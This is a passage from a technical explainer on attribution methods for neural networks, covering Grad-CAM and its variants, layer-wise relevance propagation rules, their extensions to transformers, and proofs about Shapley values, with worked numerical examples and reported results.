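| (40, 0) | (0, 6) | 18.5 | 20, −1.5 | 20, 0 | 1, 0 |

Raising the 6 to 7.9 brings the score close to zero, and raising it to 10 makes the score negative, but the final map stays the same because the ReLU removes the evidence that changed. In the last row, the positive evidence is ten times as strong, but the rescaling removes that difference from the map.

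For this architecture, Grad-CAM computes a signed, additive explanation of the logit and turns it into a highlight map in its last steps. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way, as Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Anyone who explains one of these networks at its last convolutional layer can keep the values from before the ReLU and get contributions that add up to the logit, apart from the last layer's constant. But the contributions belong to positions in the feature maps, not to pixels, and the baseline is a layer whose activations are all zero, which may not correspond to any image.

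### When other layers follow

VGG-16 instead has three fully connected layers after its convolutional layers, and every unit in them has a separate weight for every input. The derivatives therefore vary from position to position. Grad-CAM averages them over all positions, which discards these differences.

Even one fully connected layer can cause an error. Suppose a single feature map is (2, 4) and the final layer multiplies the first position by 3 and the second by −1. The score is 6 − 4 = 2. The average derivative is 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged, (2, 4). This sums to 6 instead of the score of 2, and its brightest position, the second, is the one that lowered the score.

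HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the maps:

H(i) = sum over k of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i) × Aₖ(i)

In the example this gives 6 and −4, exactly the two numbers the final layer adds. Fu and colleagues took a different approach in XGrad-CAM. They kept a single weight per map, as in Grad-CAM, but gave the derivatives at strongly activated positions more influence on it:

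αₖ = sum over i of [ Aₖ(i) / total of Aₖ ] × ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

In the example the weight is (2/6) × 3 + (4/6) × (−1) = ⅓.

| Method, before the ReLU | First position | Second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | −4 | 2 |

XGrad-CAM gets the total right, but it still gives the second position twice as much credit as the first. After rescaling, its picture is identical to Grad-CAM's. With many feature maps, the two pictures generally differ because XGrad-CAM changes the relative weights of the maps, but it can't reverse the sign at a single position within a map.

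With several layers after the chosen one, the constants inside them also affect the total. Fu and colleagues proved that if ReLUs are a network's only non-linear steps,

score = sum of (derivative × activation) + sum of (derivative × constant)

where the second sum runs over the units of all later layers. The review scorer with "good" and "not" is a small case of this. Gradient times input gave the two words −7 in total, while the score was −3. The scorer's ReLU contains the constant −1, and the derivative of the score with respect to the ReLU's input is −4. Their product is +4, which is the missing amount.

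The conditions under which each sum is guaranteed to equal the score are therefore as follows.

| Method, before the ReLU | What must follow the chosen layer |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Global average pooling and one linear layer, with no constant |
| HiResCAM | One linear layer, or several with only ReLUs between them, with no constants |
| XGrad-CAM | The same as for HiResCAM |

HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM maps always have the same total, because XGrad-CAM only spreads each feature map's share differently over the positions. Draelos and Carin prove that when a single linear layer follows the feature maps, each position's value in HiResCAM is the amount that position adds to the score, which is a stronger property than a correct total. They don't claim this for networks with several fully connected layers, where the effect of one position can depend on the others.

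Fu and colleagues measured the gap between the map's total and the class score for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs. The gap averaged 30% of the score for Grad-CAM and 5% for XGrad-CAM. By their formula, that 5% is the constants' share of the score, so HiResCAM would have the same gap. The constants mattered much more when the maps were computed at earlier layers.

### Other variants

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) addresses another weakness of Grad-CAM, which often marks only part of an object. It gives each position's derivative its own weight before summing, and it drops negative derivatives. Fu and colleagues found that the gap between Grad-CAM++'s total and the score was much larger than the score itself. They also showed five people detailed versions of both methods' maps for images with objects of two classes. The viewers named the right class about 31% of the time for Grad-CAM++ and about 71%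 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ may have done worse partly because it discards evidence against a class, and that evidence helps tell classes apart.

Ablation-CAM uses no gradients. It sets one feature map at a time to zero and takes the drop in the score as that map's total. Each total is therefore exactly the effect of removing that map alone, but, as usual with occlusion, the totals did not add up to the score, with an average error of 15%. The method also took 0.735 seconds per image. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with terms based on integrated gradients, because a gradient can understate the importance of a feature whose effect has levelled off.

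The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) wrongly lists implementation invariance among the principles behind XGrad-CAM. This principle requires two networks that give the same outputs for every input to get the same explanations. Fu and colleagues designed XGrad-CAM around two other principles, a correct total and a correct response to removing a feature map. They wrote that methods in this family violate implementation invariance because their maps depend on the choice of layer.

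### Why the ReLU is there

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only the features that raise the score of the chosen class. They reasoned that positions with negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture.

They tested this on ImageNet's localisation task, in which a method has to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and drew the box around the largest connected region. The error for VGG-16 was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

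That is a good reason for the ReLU if the aim is to find objects. But the same tests show that this task hardly measures whether a map separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every derivative with its absolute value, which counts evidence against the class as evidence for it, the error fell slightly to 58.19%. They note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so confusing classes adds little to a map's error.

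In the main comparison, which averaged over ten crops of each image, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5% with one guess per image. CAM had 57.2%, gradient maps had 61.1%, and an earlier method that passes probabilities back through the network had 70.9%. With five guesses, CAM had a lower error than Grad-CAM (45.1% against 46.4%). VGG-16 itself gave the wrong label to about 30% of the images, which accounts for much of the one-guess error. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they only measure whether a map covers the object, which doesn't establish that the network used it.

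Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never be used to test an explanation, because a network may recognise a boat by the water. They trained two networks that each end in one fully connected layer and compared the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with outlines of the objects. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects slightly better on both networks (31.8% to 29.1% and 29.4% to 28.9%), even though HiResCAM is provably correct for networks of this kind. Crowd workers also tended to find Grad-CAM's highlights bigger and rounder. Averaging the gradients seems to spread the highlight over more of the object than the network used.

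### The map for counter-evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues recover the negative evidence in a separate map by reversing the sign of every gradient before averaging. This map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the dog.

In the two-position example, the reversed weights are −½ and ¼, and the second map is (0, 1.5). Subtracting it from the first map, (2, 0), restores the signed values, (2, −1.5). This works only before the maps are rescaled for display. Rescaling turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the evidence for and against the class looks equally strong whether the score is 0.5 or 18.5.

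### A cat with a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, which is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The original image showed a boxer dog and a tiger cat. After the changes, VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" was 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted where each one was, which the researchers describe as robustness to adversarial noise.

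The maps may well be accurate, since Grad-CAM explains the logit for "tiger cat" without using the one for "airliner". A probability of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ means that the airliner's logit was about 37 higher than the cat's. Raising the airliner's logit is enough to produce that gap, so the evidence for the cat could still have been present in the same place.

In this example, though, the map omits magnitude, so a viewer sees a bright patch on the cat whether the network gives that class a high probability or one close to zero. Someone who saw only the map for "tiger cat" would have no warning that the network had been fooled, and would probably conclude that it had recognised the animal.

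Another of their experiments suggests that the magnitude lost in rescaling is useful. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the right object. Selvaraju and colleagues used a harder version, with maps for the network's five most likely classes, some of which were not in the picture. A method could reject a class if the maximum of the map for that class was below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time, against 60.30% for the method based on probabilities. Rescaling would make such rejections impossible because it sets the maximum of every map to 1.

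### Resolution and the choice of layer

For the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions. Each position corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide, though its activation depends on a larger area. The smooth edges of a Grad-CAM patch come from enlarging this coarse map to the size of the image and don't show where the evidence ends. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps as a starting point for outlining objects and found that thin bicycles went unmarked, probably because of the coarse grid. In another photograph, only the faces of two people were marked, not their clothes.

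Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient map from guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as they pass backward through the network. The product can show a cat's stripes, but the stripes come from the pixel-level map, and Grad-CAM only selects the region.

An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its filters respond to local patterns rather than objects. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from progressively earlier convolutional layers located objects less and less well. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from neighbouring layers were mostly similar but differed more where the network reduced the size of its feature maps. A Grad-CAM map is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which layer it came from.

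### Vision transformers and multimodal models

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining large vision models, still describes Grad-CAM as the most popular method designed specifically for convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then update each token with information from the others.

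Grad-CAM's formulas also apply to a vision transformer if one arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each entry of a token's vector as a channel. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image gives a grid of 14 by 14. Many vision transformers compute the class score from one extra token that doesn't belong to any patch. The final outputs of the patch tokens then have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. For these models, one has to take the feature maps from a point before the last attention layer.

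From that point on, even multiplying each activation by its own derivative does not generally give the right total, because attention multiplies activations with one another. The method counts each such product once for every factor, much as occlusion counted the interaction of "good" and "not" twice. XGrad-CAM also divides by the total of a feature map, which is safe after a ReLU, but token entries can be negative and their total can be close to zero. The total is right if a transformer averages its final patch tokens and passes the average directly to one linear layer, as CAM requires. But attention may already have moved information between patches, so a bright patch may not be where the evidence was in the image.

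Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, including the outputs of models that combine images and text. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant, Grad-CAM highlighted the lower part of the hydrant for the answer "red" and the cap for "yellow". In another example, a network correctly answered that a person was hitting a tennis ball, but the map suggested that it had relied on the context rather than the ball.

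The same procedure works for a multimodal language model. Following the gradient of an answer word's logit back to the image tokens gives a separate map for each word. These maps do not show what the model took from the question or from the words it had already written. If the text alone determines the answer, the gradients at the image may be tiny, but rescaling can still turn them into a bright patch. A simple way to check whether the model needed the image is to compare its answer with the one it gives for a blank image.

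## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the score back through the network

LRP traces the output score back to the input, whereas Grad-CAM stops at one layer of feature maps, so its heatmap is as coarse as that layer. LRP divides the score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, and repeats this until every pixel or word has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have since extended it to recurrent networks and clustering, according to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a web page by Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute that develops the method.

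### Conservation

The share of the score that a neuron gets is its relevance. Bach and colleagues set two conditions. Each neuron must pass back exactly as much relevance as it has, and an earlier neuron's relevance is the sum of what the later neurons pass to it:

sum over i of R(i ← j) = R(j)

R(i) = sum over j of R(i ← j)

Here R(i ← j) is the relevance that neuron j passes to its input i. The output neuron's relevance is the score, so under these conditions the relevance in every layer adds up to the score. The conditions apply efficiency at every neuron instead of only to the final result.

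The conditions don't specify how a neuron divides its relevance. Bach and colleagues use a linear model to show that the shares can add up to the score and still explain it wrongly. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term gives every input a share with the same sign as the score, even inputs that count against it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. Several rules satisfy the constraints, and they can explain the same prediction differently.

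### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

Suppose a neuron has no bias and two inputs that contribute +3 and −1. An input's contribution is its activation times its weight. The contributions total 2, and suppose the neuron's relevance is also 2. In the formulas below, zᵢ is the contribution of input i, z is the total, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions.

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

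Rᵢ = (zᵢ / z) × R

This gives 3 and −1. The second input worked against the neuron, so its share has the opposite sign.

The shares can become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99 and the same relevance of 2, the basic rule gives 600 and −598. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator (or subtracting it if z is negative):

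Rᵢ = zᵢ / (z + ε) × R

With ε = 1, the original neuron's shares are 2 and −0.67, which sum to 1.33, so a third of the relevance is lost. For the neuron whose contributions nearly cancel, the shares shrink to about 5.94 and −5.92, and 99% of the relevance is lost. In practice, ε is usually much smaller than 1.

The alpha-beta rule avoids this loss by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

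Rᵢ = (α zᵢ⁺/z⁺ + β zᵢ⁻/z⁻) × R, with α + β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives 2 and 0. Setting α = 2 and β = −1 gives 4 and −2. Many later papers put a minus sign in front of β, so they call the second setting "alpha 2, beta 1".

The gamma rule favours positive contributions without removing the negative ones:

Rᵢ = (zᵢ + γ zᵢ⁺) / (z + γ z⁺) × R

With γ = 1 it gives 2.4 and −0.4. As γ grows, the result approaches that of alpha 1, beta 0.

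| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| α = ½, β = ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| By absolute size | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Every rule except epsilon gives the correct sum, but the second input's share ranges from −2 to +1. The setting α = β = ½, which Bach and colleagues use to illustrate their conservation formula, gives equal credit to the input that raised the neuron's total and the one that lowered it.

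The setting α = 1, β = 0 is common in image work. If every layer uses it and the score is positive, no pixel can get a negative share. The shares still add up to the score, unlike the values in a Grad-CAM map, but like that map they show no negative evidence. Rules of this kind can also produce maps that barely depend on a network's later layers. The setting α = 2, β = −1 keeps negative evidence but inflates it. The neuron in the example has a relevance of 2 but passes back 4 and −2, and the layer below can inflate these amounts again.

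### Deep Taylor decomposition

In 2017 Montavon and colleagues published a framework, deep Taylor decomposition, that derives such rules from a common principle. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and approximates that function by a linear one around a reference point. The share of each input is then

slope for that input × (actual value − value at the reference point)

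If the relevance at the reference point is zero and the linear approximation is exact, the shares add up to the neuron's relevance. Any relevance at the reference point is not passed to any input.

In the example, let the inputs u and v both equal 1, with weights of 3 and −1. The neuron's output, which here equals its relevance, is ReLU(3u − v), and its slopes are 3 for u and −1 for v. Each rule corresponds to a different reference point.

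| Rule | Reference point (u, v) | Relevance there | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 0 | 3, −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 | 2, −0.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 2.4, −0.4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | (0.33, 1) | 0 | 2, 0 |

The basic rule compares the neuron's inputs with a state where both are zero. Alpha 1, beta 0 compares them with a state where v is unchanged and u is just low enough to switch the neuron off. v gets no relevance because it is the same in both states. The shares of 4 and −2 would need a reference point of (u, v) = (−0.33, −1), but an input that comes from a ReLU can't be negative.

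Deep Taylor decomposition therefore explains what each rule compares and gives a reason to reject some rules, but it doesn't single out one as correct. The closest point at which this neuron switches off is (0.4, 1.2), which would give shares of 1.8 and 0.2, both positive. Each neuron also has its own reference point, so the complete explanation generally has no single baseline image to inspect.

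### Different rules at different depths

Using a single rule for the whole network often works badly. On VGG-16, the basic rule gives noisy maps, and other rules applied uniformly can give almost the same map for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog". Most users therefore combine rules.

Practitioners use the basic rule or a small ε near the output, because neurons there mix evidence for many classes, and a rule that ignored negative contributions would blur the classes together. In the middle layers, a larger ε removes relevance from neurons whose inputs mostly cancel. In the early layers, the gamma or alpha-beta rule spreads relevance over a whole feature, such as an ear, instead of scattering strong positive and negative values over neighbouring pixels.

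The first layer often needs a rule of its own. A black pixel has the value 0, so under the basic rule its share is always zero, which is the problem of the black cat again. The usual replacement measures each pixel from the value that would suit the neuron least:

zᵢ = xᵢwᵢ − l wᵢ⁺ − h wᵢ⁻

where l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values, and wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. A black pixel now gets a share from any neuron that responds to darkness.

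Deep Taylor decomposition supports using different rules for pixels and hidden neurons, because pixels have a fixed range and neurons after a ReLU can't be negative. Researchers choose between the epsilon and gamma rules at a given depth mostly by which maps look better or score better in tests. The rules used in early layers also suppress negative contributions, so a map may have few negative pixels even if parts of the image counted strongly against the class.

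### What the bias takes

The neuron above had no bias, the constant that most neurons add to their weighted inputs. The review scorer does have one, the −1 inside its ReLU:

f = 2g − n − 4 ReLU(g + n − 1)

A review with both "good" and "not" scores −3. Under the basic rule, the output passes +2 directly to "good", −1 directly to "not" and −4 to the ReLU. The ReLU's total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, with 1 from each word and −1 from the bias, so it passes −4 to each word and +4 to the bias. "Good" ends up with −2, "not" with −5 and the bias with +4.

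These are the same scores for the words as gradient times input gave, and they sum to −7. Whether the rule has conserved relevance depends on what one counts. With the bias as an extra input, the total is −3, as it should be, but +4 of it belongs to nothing in the review. Bach and colleagues give the amount that reaches the actual inputs of a neuron with bias b and total z:

R × (1 − b/z)

Here b/z is −1, so the ReLU passes −8 to the words, although its own relevance is −4. A bias can therefore add relevance as well as absorb it.

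Two other ways of handling the bias make the words' shares alone add up to −3. One spreads the bias's share equally over the inputs, and the other leaves the bias out of the division. In this example both give 0 for "good" and −3 for "not", the same as the Shapley values. They agree because the two words have equal weights inside the ReLU. Replacing the ReLU's input with 2g + n − 2 changes the explanation, even though the scores of all four possible reviews stay the same.

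| Treatment of the bias | ReLU(g + n − 1): "good", "not" | ReLU(2g + n − 2): "good", "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its share | −2, −5 (bias +4) | −6, −5 (bias +8) |
| Spread equally over the words | 0, −3 | −2, −1 |
| Left out of the division | 0, −3 | −0.67, −2.33 |

In the second network, spreading the bias gives "good" most of the negative relevance, while leaving the bias out gives most of it to "not", even though both results sum to exactly −3. A paper that reports perfect conservation should therefore also report how it handled the biases.

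*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes a further risk in each treatment of the bias. Leaving out the bias can reverse signs. If a neuron's only input contributes −1, its bias is +3 and its relevance is 2, the input's share is −1/−1 = 1, so it gets +2 although it lowered the total. Spreading the bias can assign relevance to a neuron whose activation is zero, and the next step back then divides by zero or by a tiny ε.

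The alpha-beta rule can also give misleading results when scores are negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the review scorer's output passes its entire −3 directly to "good", because that word makes the only positive contribution, even though "good" raised the score. Achtibat and colleagues use a version of the gamma rule that favours negative contributions instead of positive ones when a neuron's total is negative.

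For the usual display, Bach and colleagues divide all the values by the largest absolute value, so the colours run from −1 to 1. This keeps the signs but loses the total, even an exact one. They warn that this scaling can make noise prominent when the picture contains none of the classes, and add that a common scale for a set of images can show the classifier's decisions better.

### Why normalisation and attention break the rules

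Bach and colleagues' rules suit neurons that add up weighted inputs and then apply a function to the sum. Transformers also use operations that don't have this form. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP but stopped partway through the network because it only needed the relevance of attention heads, the units that each compute one set of attention weights.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) looked for the steps where the total relevance changes. They started from gradient times input, which can be read as an LRP rule, and compared the relevance entering and leaving each component.

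The largest loss came from LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by roughly their standard deviation. It turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and it also turns (6, 2) into (1, −1). Scaling all the inputs has no effect on the output, so the products of input and gradient cancel. Ali and colleagues derive the amount that remains:

relevance of inputs = [1 − Var/(Var + ε)] × relevance of outputs

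Here Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant in the LayerNorm itself. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

Attention causes a different error. Each output of an attention head is a weighted average of token vectors,

yⱼ = sum over i of pᵢⱼ xᵢ

where the weight pᵢⱼ depends on how well tokens i and j match. The input therefore affects the output twice, through the vectors and through the weights. Ali and colleagues show that, for centred inputs, the total changes by a term that depends on the covariance between the match scores and the vectors. This covariance is usually not zero, because the model computes the match scores from the same vectors. Some heads therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

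Their solution treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become weighted sums, so the basic rule applies. In code, a few calls stop gradients from flowing through those quantities, and the rest is ordinary gradient times input.

Ali and colleagues checked whether the summed relevance matched the output score in two transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With the new rules, the sum was close to the score, with small deviations that they attributed to bias terms. With plain gradient times input, the sum was not close to the score, and for the digits the two were almost anticorrelated. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that this early version of the rules had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks, which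 may explain part of the deviations.

They also tested whether the scores put words in a useful order. Starting from a text of blank tokens, they restored the words from most to least relevant and measured the average probability of the correct class. On one set of film reviews, random order scored 0.664, gradient times input 0.847 and the full method 0.908. The LayerNorm rule alone scored 0.907 and the attention rule alone 0.855. On another set, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient times input (0.911 against 0.920). The two rules together were best on all nine datasets, but most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule.

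In one example, they explained the difference between the positive and negative scores that DistilBERT, a small language model, gave film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" had the strongest positive effect, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among the names with the strongest negative effect.

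### AttnLRP

Treating attention weights as constants leaves part of the model unexplained. If a model answers a question by matching a word in the question to a passage, the match determines the attention weights, but the word gets no relevance for its role in the match. AttnLRP, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, includes this part by sending relevance through the attention weights as well as the token vectors.

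An attention output is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a value. Giving both factors the product's full relevance would double the total, so AttnLRP gives each factor half. The Shapley value with a baseline of zero also splits the product equally, as it did the interaction of "good" and "not". AttnLRP passes relevance back unchanged through normalisation and through activation functions that act on one neuron at a time.

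Softmax, which turns match scores into attention weights, gets a new rule:

Rᵢ = xᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ × sum of all r)

Here xᵢ is a match score, sᵢ is the resulting attention weight, and rᵢ is the relevance of that weight. Suppose two tokens have match scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the first match score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0, so the remaining 0.76 is not assigned to any input.

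This loss is deliberate. Softmax outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues argue that it contains a hidden bias, which should receive some of the relevance. Earlier methods had forced softmax to conserve relevance. In one example, where LLaMA 2 answers a question about Mount Everest, two ways of doing this produced values with magnitudes as large as 10¹⁵ and heatmaps that looked like random noise, while AttnLRP's values stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP enforces exact conservation in attention's multiplication and in normalisation, but gives it up at softmax to keep the scores usable.

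To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the scores better separate important parts from unimportant ones. The table lists the results for the vision transformer ViT-B-16 and the language model LLaMA 2-7B, both now old.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
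|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. The row "constant attention weights" gives the results for the approach of Ali and colleagues. On the vision transformer, nearly all of the improvement over that approach came from the gamma rule, which raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. Sending relevance through softmax as well added only 0.13 there, but it made a larger difference for LLaMA 2, where neither version used the gamma rule.

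In a second test, Achtibat and colleagues had language models answer questions about a text and checked whether the most relevant token lay in the passage containing the answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, it did 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% when attention weights were treated as constant. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Mixtral's gap may be larger because it has extra components that multiply activations or apply softmax. AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers, did better than AttnLRP on overlap with the whole answer in Mixtral, scoring 0.83 against 0.72. The test also assumes that a model uses only the marked passage, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't quite true.

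Researchers are still revising the LRP rules for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers must also attribute relevance to token positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines differences between LRP scores and the effect of removing one input at a time.

### From input words to parts of a language model

LRP calculates a relevance for every neuron on the way back to the input, so it can also help find the parts of a model that produce an answer. Achtibat and colleagues studied Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They used AttnLRP to find a neuron in layer 17 that responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron linked to sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The experiment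 shows that the two neurons can change the output, but strong amplification may push the model far outside its normal behaviour.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested the idea more systematically. They compared LRP with activation patching, which replaces the activation of one component with its value from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. This measures the effect of the swap directly, but it needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

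estimated effect = (activation from other prompt − original activation) × gradient

Gradients are unreliable in deep networks, so RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient in the formula with an LRP coefficient, which is an activation's relevance divided by its value. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the basic rule for linear layers and a rule for activation functions, and they treated LayerNorm's divisor as a constant. In models with multiplicative gates, where one activation scales another, they halved the relevance, as AttnLRP does. They used no special rule for attention.

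Their task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to". In the second prompt, the two people swapped roles. The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the two names for 100 pairs of prompts and calculated how well each estimate correlated with the real effects of patching. The table lists attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

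| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, with the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small the only exception. These comparisons are stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because activation patching measures the effect of each component. The improvement from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large is the most extreme case. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only 0.549 to 0.622. One model isn't enough to show that accuracy falls with size, but the near-perfect results for small models may not carry over to large ones.

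Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also searched for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. The behaviour was subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and the components were features that a separate network had extracted from the model's activations. They measured how much of the model's performance remained when only the circuit was active:

faithfulness = (circuit − model with everything replaced by averages) / (full model − model with everything replaced by averages)

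About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while circuits built from single neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along the path from one input to the other. The evaluation left out the first third of each circuit, where components tend to respond to particular words. Researchers have continued to work on low-compute attribution to components, for instance in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026).

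### Computation, access and rules

An LRP explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest saves memory but requires a second forward pass. Methods that delete one token at a time need a forward pass for each token, or 1,000 passes for a text of 1,000 tokens. Achtibat and colleagues left KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples, out of their language-model tests because it required too much computation.

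The speed depends on the software. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, includes a version that applies the formulas literally, which its developers describe as slow. It is faster to alter the gradients inside the network and multiply the result by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for forecasting models, then averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples. The averages rank the inputs by importance, but they no longer show whether a contribution was positive or negative, and they no longer add up to a forecast.

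LRP needs a model's weights and internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface. They can use LIME or occlusion if the interface returns a score.

Each new type of layer also needs a rule, and an unsuitable one can lose nearly all the relevance, as happened with LayerNorm. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to reduce the number of new rules needed by running LRP on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records for computing gradients. A rule for multiplication or addition can then work for many architectures. Users must still choose settings such as γ, which Achtibat and colleagues had to tune for each vision transformer and dataset. If a user picks γ because it does well in a removal test, a good result in the same test is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

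## What has been proved about sums, signs and equivalences

LIME users have to choose a kernel width, and LRP users have to choose a rule for every layer. In the two-word film review, the score for "good" ranged from −2 to 0 depending on such choices. Proofs can settle some of them by showing that only one set of scores satisfies a short list of required properties. Other proofs identify questions that cannot be answered from such scores.

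### One solution, once absence is defined

Lundberg and Lee start from the general form of an additive explanation,

g(z′) = φ₀ + sum over i of φᵢ z′ᵢ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if part i of the input is present and 0 if it is absent. They then require three properties. Under local accuracy, their name for efficiency, g must equal the model's output when it describes the complete input. Under missingness, a part that the input lacks gets a score of zero. Consistency concerns changes to the model. If adding a part now raises the output by at least as much as before, whichever other parts are present, then the part's score must not fall.

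They prove that, for a given way of representing absent parts, only Shapley values have all three properties. They derive this from a 1985 result in game theory by Peyton Young.

Shapley's own argument of 1953, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, is easier to follow and uses slightly different properties. Besides efficiency, it requires equal scores for interchangeable parts (symmetry), a score of zero for a part that never changes the output, and linearity, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Any model of on–off parts is a constant plus a weighted sum of simple games, one for each group of parts. A simple game has the value 1 if the whole group is present and 0 otherwise, so parts outside the group score 0 and the members share the 1 equally. The review scorer, for example, combines three simple games, one for each word and one for the pair, with weights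 2, −1 and −4. Adding the weighted scores gives the familiar 0 and −3, and by linearity no other scores are possible.

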